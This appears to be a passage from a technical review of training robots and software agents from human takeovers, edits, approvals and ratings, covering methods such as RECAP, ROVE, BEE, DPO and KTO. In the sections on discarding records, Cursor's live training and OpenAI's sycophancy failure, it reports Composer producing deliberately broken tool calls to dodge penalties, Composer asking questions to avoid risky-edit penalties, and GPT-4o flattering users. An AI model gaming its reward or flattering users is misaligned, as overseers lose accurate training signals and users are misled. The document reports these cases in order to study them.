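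HIL-SERL also learns each task's policy from scratch, which limits it on longer jobs. When Zhao and colleagues gave it 90 attempts at hanging up a packet of snacks, it never succeeded alone, and the operator had to steer more than 90% of the time. The newer *EXPO-FT* (Dong, Hung and colleagues, 2026) starts with a large pretrained robot model instead. Such models plan several movements at once, so when a person takes over partway through a plan, the software overwrites only the movements the person replaced and stores the mixed sequence. On tasks such as flipping an egg and threading string lights, the robot succeeded in 30 out of 30 tests after an average of 19 minutes of practice data, by which time the operators no longer had to step in. A run of 30 successes is still compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 10%.

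### RECAP's good and bad markers

Amin and colleagues trained their laundry and espresso robot with a method called RECAP. Its reward favours fast success, and its value function predicts how much time remains, so an action's advantage shows whether the robot gained or lost time. The next step is to use those advantages to improve the policy.

Large robot models make this difficult because many reinforcement-learning methods need the probability of each action, which the models' way of generating movements doesn't readily give. RECAP avoids the problem by adding text to the model's input during training: "Advantage: positive" for every action whose advantage is above a threshold for that task, and "Advantage: negative" for the rest. The model learns to reproduce both kinds of action. In deployment, its input always contains the positive marker, so it produces the kind of action that had that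 marker in training.

The effect is to reweight the old behaviour:

new probability of an action ∝ old probability × chance that the action gets a positive marker

Suppose a robot grips a sleeve from the left 80% of the time and from the right 20%. Gripping from the left earns a positive marker 25% of the time, and from the right 75%. Multiplying each grip's frequency by its marker rate gives 0.20 for the left and 0.15 for the right, so the new policy grips from the right 43% of the time. If the robot practises again and the marker rates stay the same, this rises to 69%.

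Amin and colleagues run the whole method as follows:

1. Pre-train a value function and the robot model on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations from many tasks and robots.
2. Fine-tune the model on demonstrations of one task, all marked positive.
3. Let the robot attempt the task. Operators watch some of the attempts and step in when needed, and people label each attempt a success or a failure.
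4. Retrain the value function on all the data for that task. It sorts the possible outcomes into 201 bands and predicts the probability of each.
5. Recompute the markers and retrain the model, starting from the pre-trained version so that errors don't build up over the rounds.
6. Repeat from step 3.

Human corrections skip the advantage test and always get a positive marker. The robot's own actions in the same attempt still go through the test, so the method can learn that the movements before a takeover were bad.

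Compared with the same model after step 2, RECAP more than doubled completed jobs per hour for espresso and the hardest laundry, and roughly halved the failure rate. Success was above 90% on every task except the hardest laundry. The robot also made espresso for 13 hours straight.

The experiments provide less evidence about the corrections themselves. For T-shirts and shorts, the team used no corrections, and two rounds of 300 attempts still raised output by 50%. In another test, the robot had to fold an orange T-shirt with the collar facing up, starting from a position that often led it to fold the collar under. After two rounds of 600 attempts, again without corrections, it succeeded 97% of the time. For box assembly, each round combined 600 unaided attempts with 360 that included takeovers. Output fell after the first round but reached twice the starting level after the second. The team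 didn't run the box test without takeovers, so it's unclear how much they contributed.

Amin and colleagues compared the markers with two other ways of using the same data. One gave more weight to actions with a higher advantage, and the other was PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning method. With either one, the robot completed far fewer T-shirts and shorts per hour than with the markers. The weighting method had a reasonable success rate but made the robot slow.

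Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ALOE*, criticise the value function because it learns from everything in the store, including attempts by older and worse policies. Its estimates therefore reflect the average of that history rather than the robot's current ability. Suppose the store holds 900 old attempts to recover from a slipping grip, of which 30% succeeded, and 100 recent ones, of which 90% did. The average is 36%, so the value function will keep predicting failure when the grip slips, long after the robot has learned to recover. ALOE instead estimates what would happen if the current policy carried on from each point. It had the highest success rate on all four of their real tasks, with 60 tests each, though they compared it with RECAP on only one, assembling a phone.

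### Corrections from an awkward interface

Operators can often correct a simple robot arm smoothly, but a humanoid robot with fingers is much harder to take over. *ROVE* (2026), from the robotics company XPENG and three universities, describes operators who put on motion-capture equipment and line up their own body with the robot's before taking control. Even skilled operators then hesitate, pull the hand back or spend time getting used to the robot's position, so a robot trained to copy the whole takeover also learns to hesitate.

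ROVE therefore splits each takeover into an adaptation stage, when the operator is still adjusting, and a recovery stage, when the task starts to move forward again. It adds a penalty of 500 steps at the end of the adaptation stage, the same as for a failed attempt. This assigns low values to the trouble that led to the takeover and to the operator's early fumbling, while the recovery can still receive high values.

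ROVE also makes the value function optimistic by giving more weight to outcomes that are better than predicted. An ordinary value function predicts the average outcome, so clumsy recoveries lower its prediction and then look acceptable by comparison. As an illustration, suppose each step scores −1, and half the recoveries from some position take 100 more steps while half take 500. The average is −300, so an action that leads to a recovery in 200 steps looks good. If better-than-expected outcomes count nine times as much as worse ones, the prediction becomes −140 and the same action looks poor. ROVE then gives a positive marker only to the top 30% of actions, whether a person or the robot performed them.

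Over three rounds of practice, the success rate rose from 45% to 80% for wiping a whiteboard and from 56.7% to 86.7% for putting bread in a toaster. HG-DAgger, which copied every human action from the takeovers, ended with a lower success rate than its starting policy on both tasks.

ROVE also did better on average than RECAP, but this is weak evidence about RECAP's rule for corrections. The RECAP version in the test already included the penalty after the adaptation stage, and it marked only the recovery stage as positive, which is stricter than the original. It also had a different value function, so either difference could explain the gap. A separate test of when to apply the penalty is also inconclusive. Moving the penalty to the start of the takeover cut success from 65% to 50%, but that is a difference of three successes in 20 whiteboard tests.

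### Measuring how consistent corrections are

Zhao and colleagues instead judge the quality of corrections by how consistent they are for each joint. An operator plugging in a phone charger may move one joint in almost the same way at every takeover and another quite differently each time. Across the seven joints of the arm they studied, the spread of the corrections varied by about a factor of three. Their method, BEE, keeps the robot close to the human corrections where these agree and leaves it freer where they don't.

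It starts with a pretrained robot model that proposes a movement. A second model learns from past takeovers how a person would change that proposal, and gives an average change and a spread *σ* for each dimension of the movement, such as each joint. The policy then looks for the movement with the highest estimated reward, while staying fairly close to the original proposal and keeping this quantity below a limit:

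deviation = average over dimensions of (policy's action − predicted human action)² / *σ*²

If two joints have spreads of 0.1 and 0.3 and the deviation limit is 0.3, moving the first joint 0.15 away from the human action gives a deviation of 1.1, which is over the limit. The same change in the second joint gives 0.13, which is within it.

Each method in the comparison had 90 attempts per real task and 45 for the simulated one, including those used to collect corrections in advance. The table gives success rates over 60 tests per task. RLT also learns from takeovers, but it stores the person's action in place of the model's proposal. DSRL can't use corrections.

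| Task | Starting model | DSRL | RLT | BEE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plugging in a phone charger | 90.0% | 93.3% | 58.3% | 100% |
| Hanging up a snack packet | 0% | 13.3% | 21.7% | 85.0% |
| Aligning a cloth | 36.7% | 31.7% | 73.3% | 90.0% |
| Placing a bowl (simulated) | 28.3% | 30.0% | 76.7% | 90.0% |
| Average | 38.8% | 42.1% | 57.5% | 91.2% |

The gap between 91.2% and 42.1% mostly shows the benefit of having corrections. The gap between 91.2% and 57.5% is more relevant, although Zhao and colleagues had to write their own version of RLT, which reached 96.7% on the charger with about three times as much practice. Their tests with parts of BEE removed are the best evidence for the idea itself. Replacing the separate limits for each dimension with a single overall limit made no difference on the charger, where success was already close to 100%, but greatly reduced success on the snack packet.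 Training the policy directly on the raw corrections was among the worst options there.

But an operator's corrections can be consistent and still be wrong. If the operator always pulls a joint too far, the spread will be small and BEE will hold the robot to the mistake. The method also predicts a single average. If half of an operator's corrections go left around a vase and half go right, the average goes straight into it, although the large spread would loosen the limit. Zhao and colleagues name training with several operators as future work, and their different habits would make both problems more likely.

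### When copying helps and when it hurts

The methods differ most in how they treat an imperfect takeover. Suppose a laundry robot keeps tugging at a snagged sleeve, and an operator takes over, hesitates for two seconds, then frees the sleeve.

| Method | The robot's last tug | The operator's hesitation | Freeing the sleeve |
|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | Discards it | Copies it | Copies it |
| IWR | Copies it at low weight | Copies it at high weight | Copies it at high weight |
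| RLIF | Penalises it | Learns whether another takeover follows | Learns whether another takeover follows |
| HIL-SERL | Learns whether success follows | Learns whether success follows | Learns whether success follows |
| RECAP | Marks it by its advantage | Marks it good | Marks it good |
| ROVE | Marks it by its advantage | Marks it by its advantage, with a penalty at the end | Marks it by its advantage |
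| BEE | Learns whether success follows | Uses it to estimate the usual correction and its spread | Uses it to estimate the usual correction and its spread |

Copying corrections clearly improves policies in some conditions, but it has made them worse in others. HG-DAgger raised success on the simulated coffee machine from 52% to 69.6%, and IWR raised it further. But when Zhao and colleagues applied DAgger to the phone charger, success fell from 90% to 63.3%. The charger robot was already good, so a person's movements were more likely to be worse than its own. ROVE's starting policies were much weaker, but the controls were so awkward that the corrections still did harm. A team could therefore copy corrections early on, when the robot is poor and the controls are easy to use, and later judge the corrections by their results instead. It should also compare each retrained policy with the previous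 one, because more corrections don't always improve it.

This may account for part of the disagreement between RECAP and ROVE. Amin and colleagues used expert operators and arms with simple grippers, so nearly every correction may well have been good enough to mark as positive. They also relied on the robot's own practice to improve speed. Their rule would be riskier with novices, whose corrections improved policies much less than experts' did in the BlenDAgger study.

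Judging corrections by their results requires a reliable success signal and a value function that can distinguish good movements from poor ones after a few dozen attempts. When the value function can't do this, copying a competent person may be safer than relying on its estimates.

*ReF-HIL* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is a compromise between the two. It learns which actions resemble something a person has done in a similar situation and draws a boundary around them. Training lets the robot look for the action with the highest estimated value inside the boundary, without a penalty for differing from the person, and pulls it back if it goes outside. The bounded region can have several separate parts, so it can include both ways around a vase but exclude the collision in between. The method also ranks up to ten of the robot's actions before each takeover below what a policy trained on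 successful human examples would have done.

On five real tasks, robots trained this way reached 90% success after 18 to 63 minutes of practice. Their final success rates were between 91.7% and 100%, higher than those of HG-DAgger and HIL-SERL. The boundary speeds up learning because the robot doesn't waste time on wild movements, but it also makes the robot unlikely to find a method that no operator has tried.

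### Learning the reason for a correction

All of these methods learn from the movements in a takeover or from its timing, so they may need many corrections before what they learn works in a new kitchen. *OOPSIERECOVER* (Bahety, Peri and colleagues, 2026) tries to infer the reason for the correction. The operator takes over and also explains the problem in words, for example by saying that the robot should keep a mug upright when placing it on a plate. A vision-language model, which handles both images and text, then writes this rule as a small program that checks when the rule applies and scores how badly a movement breaks it.

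The system checks the program against every recorded correction of the same kind. It uses the moments before each takeover to set how serious a violation must be before the rule takes effect. When the robot works alone, its original model, unchanged, proposes several movements, and the program picks the one that breaks the rule least while still making progress on the task.

With five to eight corrections per task, robots in the real-world tests made 61.0% of the possible progress, compared with 35.1% for the next-best method. The rules also worked with new object positions and scenes. But 61% is still far from reliable, and the approach suits mistakes that someone can describe.

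## Training on approvals, edits and ratings

Teams that train software agents often have far more feedback than teams that train robots, because software can log every approval, edit and complaint. But much of this feedback is ambiguous. A user who presses "allow" may not have read the command, whereas an operator who grabs a robot's controls clearly wants something to change.

In one record, the agent told to "clean up old branches" proposes deleting 14 remote branches that nobody has changed for six months. The user takes five off the list because they contain unmerged work, and deletes the rest. To learn from this edit, developers have to log it, work out which action it concerns, decide whether to keep it, reconcile it with other people's judgments and convert it into a training signal. They then have to test the new model before releasing it.

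### Logging the record

| Field | What it holds in this case |
|---|---|
| Context | The instruction, the earlier conversation and the branch list the agent had read |
| Proposal | The exact command and what the user's screen showed |
| Response | The edited command and how long the user took |
| Policy version | The model, its instructions and its tools |
| Chance of review | How likely it was that a person would review this command |

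A missing field can make the record useless. Without the branch list, the record shows that the user removed five names but not that those branches were unmerged. Without the policy version, developers can't tell whether the feedback is out of date. The last field is easy to forget, but developers need it to estimate how often the agent errs when nobody is checking.

A complete log also creates a privacy problem because it may contain a company's code, a password or a colleague's name. Approving a command does not give a developer permission to train on it, so developers should ask for that permission separately. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation also gives people the right, with exceptions, to have their personal data erased. A model trained on a record may retain some trace of it in its parameters even after the record is deleted from the log.

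### Finding the action behind the response

Before proposing the deletion, the agent listed the branches, chose a six-month cut-off and built a pattern. In the edit, the user objected to the cut-off rule, not the listing. A simple approach assigns each user response to everything the agent did since the user's previous message.

Zhao, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction*, tested this approach in simulated customer service. Their method scores a reply +1 if the user confirms something or supplies information the agent asked for. It scores −1 if the user challenges a proposal, asks for clarification or changes their mind, and 0 if the reply is vague. Then

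advantage of a stretch of work = advantage of the whole conversation + *λ* × (reaction − average reaction) / spread of reactions

The average and spread come from other attempts at the same task that reached the same turn. The value of *λ* stays at 0.5 or below so that the task's verified outcome counts for more than the user's reactions.

Across nine sets of tasks, average success was 40.6% for a smaller model and 52.7% for a larger one, compared with 34.7% and 42.5% after training on outcomes alone. Most of the improvement came from telecom support tasks. The gain disappeared when every reaction was shifted by one stretch of work, though this was tested in only one training run. The simulated user labelled the intention behind each of its replies, which real users don't do. If the user changed its mind, that counted against the agent even when the agent had done nothing wrong.

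A reply can also describe what the agent should have done. *OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) extracts both a judgment of the last action and any direction for improving it, and trains the agent on them while it stays in use. Directions contain more information than judgments but are rarer. *Learning from Online User Feedback for Shopping Agents* (2026) also found the two kinds of feedback complementary. Feedback from shoppers' behaviour improved the recommendations, while criticism during the conversation improved how the agent dealt with their concerns. Training on behaviour first and criticism second worked better than the reverse.

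### Deciding what to discard

An agent can learn to exploit a rule that discards malformed training records. Cursor, which makes a code editor, trains its coding agent Composer on users' responses. It originally discarded examples in which Composer had called a tool incorrectly. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report that Composer then learned to produce broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because discarded examples were never penalized. Cursor now counts broken calls as negative examples.

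Discarding poor work can also throw away useful material, since a failed attempt to fix a bug may still contain a good deal of correct code. In *The Verification Horizon* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen Team trained models on coding sessions in which each stretch of work was labeled positive, neutral or negative. A model trained to copy every stretch equally averaged 41.8% across three benchmarks. Leaving out the negative stretches lowered this to 37.2%, while keeping them at 80% weight raised it to 44.4%. The right weight is hard to guess, however, because 50% gave the worst result, at 35.1%.

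Silence is also hard to interpret. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open-source imitation of Cursor's training for code suggestions. The software logs a rejection if the user doesn't accept a suggestion within 10 seconds, even if the user only stopped to answer the phone. Discarding every silence would also be a mistake, because people often ignore bad suggestions. A separate "no response" label at least lets developers check how much their results depend on how they treat silence.

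### Approvals from people who didn't look

Approvals are the most plentiful labels and often the worst. Suppose 10 of 1,000 proposed commands are dangerous. If reviewers catch 13.6% of the dangerous ones, as the paid testers in Anthropic's study did, about nine dangerous commands will enter the data as approved, on average.

86% of the labels on dangerous commands are wrong, even though only 0.9% of all labels are. Collecting more labels doesn't help. With 100,000 commands, about 864 of the 1,000 dangerous ones would still have an approval.

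These labels also make a bad test. A model that approves every command agrees with 99.9% of them, while a model that correctly refuses only the 10 dangerous commands agrees with 99.1%. A team that picks the model with the highest agreement would therefore pick the one that approves everything.

Under these assumptions, an approval lowers the probability that a command is dangerous only from 1% to 0.87%. A refusal is much stronger evidence. Developers can test their own reviewers, as Anthropic did, and weight approvals accordingly. They can also look for signs that a reviewer was paying attention. For example, the user who removed five branches from the list had evidently read it.

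### Reconciling annotators

Suppose the team asks three annotators whether deleting all 14 branches would have been harmful. Ana says yes, and Ben and Carl say no. A majority vote would label the proposal harmless, even if Ana is usually right and the other two are often wrong.

In 1979 Dawid and Skene published a method that estimates each annotator's error rates and weighs the answers accordingly:

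P(truth given the answers) ∝ P(truth) × product over annotators of P(that annotator's answer given the truth)

Suppose half of such proposals are harmful, Ana is right 90% of the time, and Ben and Carl are each right 60% of the time. The score for "harmful" is 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.072, and the score for "harmless" is 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.018. The probability of harm is therefore 0.072 / 0.090 = 80%, even though Ben and Carl both judged the proposal harmless. If only a tenth of proposals were harmful, the probability would be 31%.

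The team doesn't need to know these accuracies in advance. The method first assumes the majority answers are correct and estimates each person's error rates from them. It then uses those rates to recalculate which answers are probably correct, and repeats the two steps until the estimates stabilize.

This works because the pattern of agreement reveals who is accurate. In the simplest case, the two answers are equally common, each person is equally accurate on both, and their mistakes are independent. For any two people,

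2 × agreement rate − 1 = (2 × first person's accuracy − 1) × (2 × second person's accuracy − 1)

Ana would agree with Ben and with Carl 58% of the time each, and Ben and Carl would agree with each other 52% of the time. The left-hand sides are therefore 0.16, 0.16 and 0.04. We can calculate Ana's factor from these without knowing any of the right answers. It is √(0.16 × 0.16 / 0.04) = 0.8, which means her accuracy is 90%.

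The full method estimates a separate error rate for each true answer. This matters for approvals, because someone who approves everything is always right about harmless commands and always wrong about dangerous ones. But the method still assumes that people make mistakes independently. If Ben and Carl both approve by reflex, they will agree almost all the time, and the method may count Ana's objections as false alarms. Including some records with known answers helps prevent this.

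### When disagreement is information

Dawid and Skene's method also assumes there is one right answer. Ana might know that another team still uses two of the branches, in which case the disagreement shows that the agent should have asked that team. If annotators disagree about how long a summary should be, they may just have different tastes.

One way to tell whether a disagreement is noise or a real difference is to ask the same people again a week later. Those who contradict themselves were probably careless or unsure. If people repeat their earlier answers, developers should keep the disagreement in the data, along with who said what and why. The agent can then learn whose preference applies, or learn to ask.

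### From comparisons to a reward model or DPO

The user's edit gives the learner a pair, with the edited command preferred to the original. A reward model trains on such pairs with a loss based on the Bradley-Terry formula:

loss = −log *σ*(reward of preferred − reward of rejected), where *σ*(*x*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*x*))

If the model scores the edited command 2 points higher, the loss is 0.13. If it scores the original 2 points higher, the loss is 2.13. Reinforcement learning then trains the policy to maximise

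average reward − *β* × divergence from the reference model

The reference model is the policy before this training. The penalty keeps the policy's outputs close to the kind on which the reward model is reliable.

In direct preference optimization (DPO), Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, removed the separate reward model. They start from the known solution to the problem above, in which *π*(*y*) is the policy's probability of output *y* and *Z* is a constant that makes the probabilities sum to one:

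*π*(*y*) = *π*<sub>ref</sub>(*y*) × exp(reward of *y* / *β*) / *Z*

Rearranged, this gives the reward in terms of the policy:

reward of *y* = *β* log(*π*(*y*) / *π*<sub>ref</sub>(*y*)) + *β* log *Z*

*Z* is hard to compute, but it is the same for both outputs in a pair, so it disappears when one reward is subtracted from the other. Putting the difference into the reward model's loss gives

DPO loss = −log *σ*(*β* log(*π*(preferred) / *π*<sub>ref</sub>(preferred)) − *β* log(*π*(rejected) / *π*<sub>ref</sub>(rejected)))

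Before training, both ratios are 1 and the loss is 0.69. If *β* is 0.1 and training doubles the probability of the edited command while halving that of the original, the loss falls to 0.63. DPO was much simpler than the usual reinforcement learning and did at least as well in tests on models with up to 6 billion parameters. A separate reward model is still useful for scoring new outputs.

DPO can also produce a policy that mostly ignores a minority preference. Suppose 60% of users prefer short summaries and 40% prefer long ones, the reference model produces each equally often, and *β* is 0.1. The policy that minimises the loss makes short summaries (0.6 / 0.4)<sup>10</sup>, or about 58, times as likely as long ones, so about 98% of users get a short summary.

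### From single approvals to KTO

Most approvals don't come in pairs, because the user saw only one proposal. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, developed a method that needs only a label of good or bad for each output. It takes its name from Kahneman and Tversky, whose prospect theory holds that people judge gains and losses against a reference point. For each output, the method first computes

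*r* = log(*π*(output) / *π*<sub>ref</sub>(output))

The loss is then

- approved output: *λ*<sub>D</sub> × (1 − *σ*(*β*(*r* − *z*)))
- refused output: *λ*<sub>U</sub> × (1 − *σ*(*β*(*z* − *r*)))

Here *z* is an estimate of how far the policy has moved from the reference model overall. Training reduces the loss by making approved outputs more likely, and refused outputs less likely, relative to that shift.

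The weights *λ*<sub>D</sub> and *λ*<sub>U</sub> correct for unequal numbers of approvals and refusals. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend that the total weight of the approvals be 1 to 1.5 times that of the refusals, and suggest giving refusals more weight where avoiding harm matters most. With 970 approvals and 30 refusals, the 1 to 1.5 range makes each refusal count 22 to 32 times as much as an approval, so a mistaken refusal also does 22 to 32 times as much damage as a mistaken approval.

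KTO matched or beat DPO on models with 1 to 30 billion parameters. With one 7-billion-parameter model, it still beat DPO after losing 90% of the good examples. That test had many bad examples for every good one, whereas approval logs have the opposite imbalance. KTO also learns little from an output whose label strongly conflicts with what the policy already does. This protects it from some wrong labels but could also make it ignore a rare, correct refusal.

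The Qwen Team adapted KTO to long coding sessions by applying it to each stretch of work labeled positive or negative and training the model to imitate the neutral stretches as usual. Compared with plain imitation, this raised the success rate from 54.2% to 59.8% on a standard set of bug fixes and from 14.8% to 28.1% on the company's internal benchmark. An AI judge also found that the model wasted less effort and communicated better on the tasks it still failed.

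### From edits to targets, pairs and costs

*Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways an agent can learn from an edit: copy the edited version, treat the edited and original versions as a preference pair, or treat the amount of editing as a penalty to reduce. Copying works well if the user fixed everything. If the user fixed only the worst part, copying also teaches the agent the remaining faults, while a preference pair implies only that the edited version is better than the original.

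They tested copying and pairs on summaries and emails, with a language model playing the user. "Thorough" users corrected every departure from their preferences in the training data, and "partial" users corrected only some. The table shows how much a thorough user then had to edit the trained agents' output, as a fraction of its length.

| Training method | Summaries, thorough | Summaries, partial | Emails, thorough | Emails, partial |
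|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Copy the edits | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| DPO on pairs | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Both losses together | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Choose among the trained policies during use | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

Copying partial edits of summaries barely helped, as expected. DPO did better on those, but training it on thorough edits produced worse summaries than no training at all. DPO policies also tended to repeat text. Combining the two losses worked very well for summaries but did little for emails with partial edits. The last method tries the policies on real requests and increasingly uses whichever one needs the least editing. It was never the best, but it had the smallest worst-case gap, so it is a sensible choice when a team doesn't know how thoroughly its users edit.

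### Preferences the agent can read

Training a separate model for every user is expensive, and one edit is too little data anyway. The agent can instead write down what the edit implies, such as "Delete only merged branches". Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*, proposed a method called CIPHER that does this without changing the model's parameters:

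1. Find the earlier tasks most similar to the new one, and combine the preferences stored with them into one description.
2. Produce a response using that description.
3. If the user makes more than minor edits, have a language model write a preference that explains them. Otherwise keep the description the agent used.
4. Store the result with the task.

Over 200 tasks with a simulated user, CIPHER cut editing by 31% for summaries and 73% for emails. Matching preferences to similar tasks was important. A method that inferred one preference from the early edits and applied it to every document led to 35% more editing of summaries than no learning. Users can also read, correct or delete a written preference, which avoids much of the difficulty of removing data from a trained model.

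The agent may still not follow the preference. *TellOnce* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) took corrections from real coding sessions and tested whether six models obeyed them in later tasks. The models satisfied 31.6% of the preferences without seeing them and 55.0% with all of them in the prompt. Showing only the relevant ones made no real difference. Compliance rose to 70.1% when each preference came with a description of where it applied and how to check it, and software checked the agent's work against it.

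Their system, TellOnce, writes such rules automatically. It decides whether a correction should last and whether it applies to one project or all of them. It then tests each check on invented examples before using it. In one benchmark with simulated users, GPT-5.6 Sol violated 39.2% of preferences with TellOnce and 81.5% with the best competing memory system. For the branch record, the obvious check is whether a branch has been merged, which software can determine before the command runs.

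### Actions that nobody reviewed

All these methods learn only from the feedback an agent has collected, and an agent that asks only about commands it considers risky gets labels only for those. The missing labels can stay missing because the agent has no reason to ask for them. In Liang and colleagues' example, the agent had no reason to ask Kate about drinks again once it had stored an answer.

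Suppose an agent runs 10,000 commands and asks about 1,000 of them. Careful reviewers find that 100 of those are harmful, but another 180 harmful commands are among the 9,000 that run without review. Estimating from the labels would put the share of harmful commands at 10%, when it is actually 2.8%. The labels also leave out nearly two thirds of the harmful commands, so a model trained on them would learn little about commands that look safe but aren't.

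A small random audit can correct the estimate. If annotators check 5% of the unreviewed commands, or 450, they will find nine harmful ones on average. Each of these had a 1 in 20 chance of selection, so it stands for 20 commands. This is called inverse-probability weighting:

estimated rate = sum over harmful commands found of (1 / chance of review) / total number of commands

| Method | Calculation | Estimate |
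|---|---|---|
| Use only the commands the agent asked about | 100 / 1,000 | 10% |
| Add the audit without weights | 109 / 1,450 | 7.5% |
| Weight by the chance of review | (100 × 1 + 9 × 20) / 10,000 | 2.8% |

The estimate from a single audit can differ from this average. If the audit found five harmful commands, the estimate would be 2.0%, and if it found 14, it would be 3.8%. Developers can use the same weights in training, but a record with a 1 in 1,000 chance of review would count as 1,000 records. They often cap the weights to limit this effect and accept some bias in return. Weighting cannot correct for commands that had no chance of review.

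The auditors also have to be careful, because if they caught only 13.6% of harmful commands, they would find about one of the nine. They should see irreversible commands before those run.

### Cursor's training on live responses

Cursor's Tab feature predicts a programmer's next change and shows it as a suggestion, which the programmer can accept by pressing Tab. In September 2025, Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, reported that it handled over 400 million requests a day. A simplified version of its reward gives 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, then

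expected reward = 0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25

The model therefore learns to make a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. The training method needs data from the current version of the model, so Cursor released each new version to users and collected their responses within two hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. If both changes are relative, users accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01), so the improvement came from showing fewer unwanted ones.

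By March 2026 Cursor was training Composer in a similar way and could release an improved version every five hours. Each version must first pass a set of automated tests. In a comparison on live users, the share of Composer's edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. The gains are modest, and Cursor gives no margin of error. Tracking whether code stays is better than tracking whether users accept it, because they have had time to find faults, though bad code can stay too.

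Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions to avoid the penalty for risky edits, because part of its reward depended on the edits it made. Cursor noticed that Composer was editing less and less, and changed the reward. A team that judged the agent only by how often it asked before a risky edit might have mistaken these questions for caution.

### OpenAI's sycophancy failure

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward signal. Together with other changes, this weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

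Ratings were one possible cause, but the update also changed how the model used memory and more recent data. OpenAI offered only an early assessment of how these changes had combined, though it acknowledged that user feedback can favour agreeable answers. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

The tests before release had looked good, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy. Its small user trial measured things like ratings, preferences and usage. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the users in the trial liked it. That trial was a poor check on the new reward because both relied partly on the same ratings, so a model that had learned to win approval by flattery would do well on both.

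OpenAI changed the model's instructions on the Sunday and began restoring the previous version on the Monday, which took about 24 hours. It has since promised to test for sycophancy and to let concerns about behaviour block a release even when metrics look good. Agents that take actions require more caution, because restoring the old model doesn't recover any branches the new one deleted. Developers should first try a new version with a few users, and only on reversible actions.
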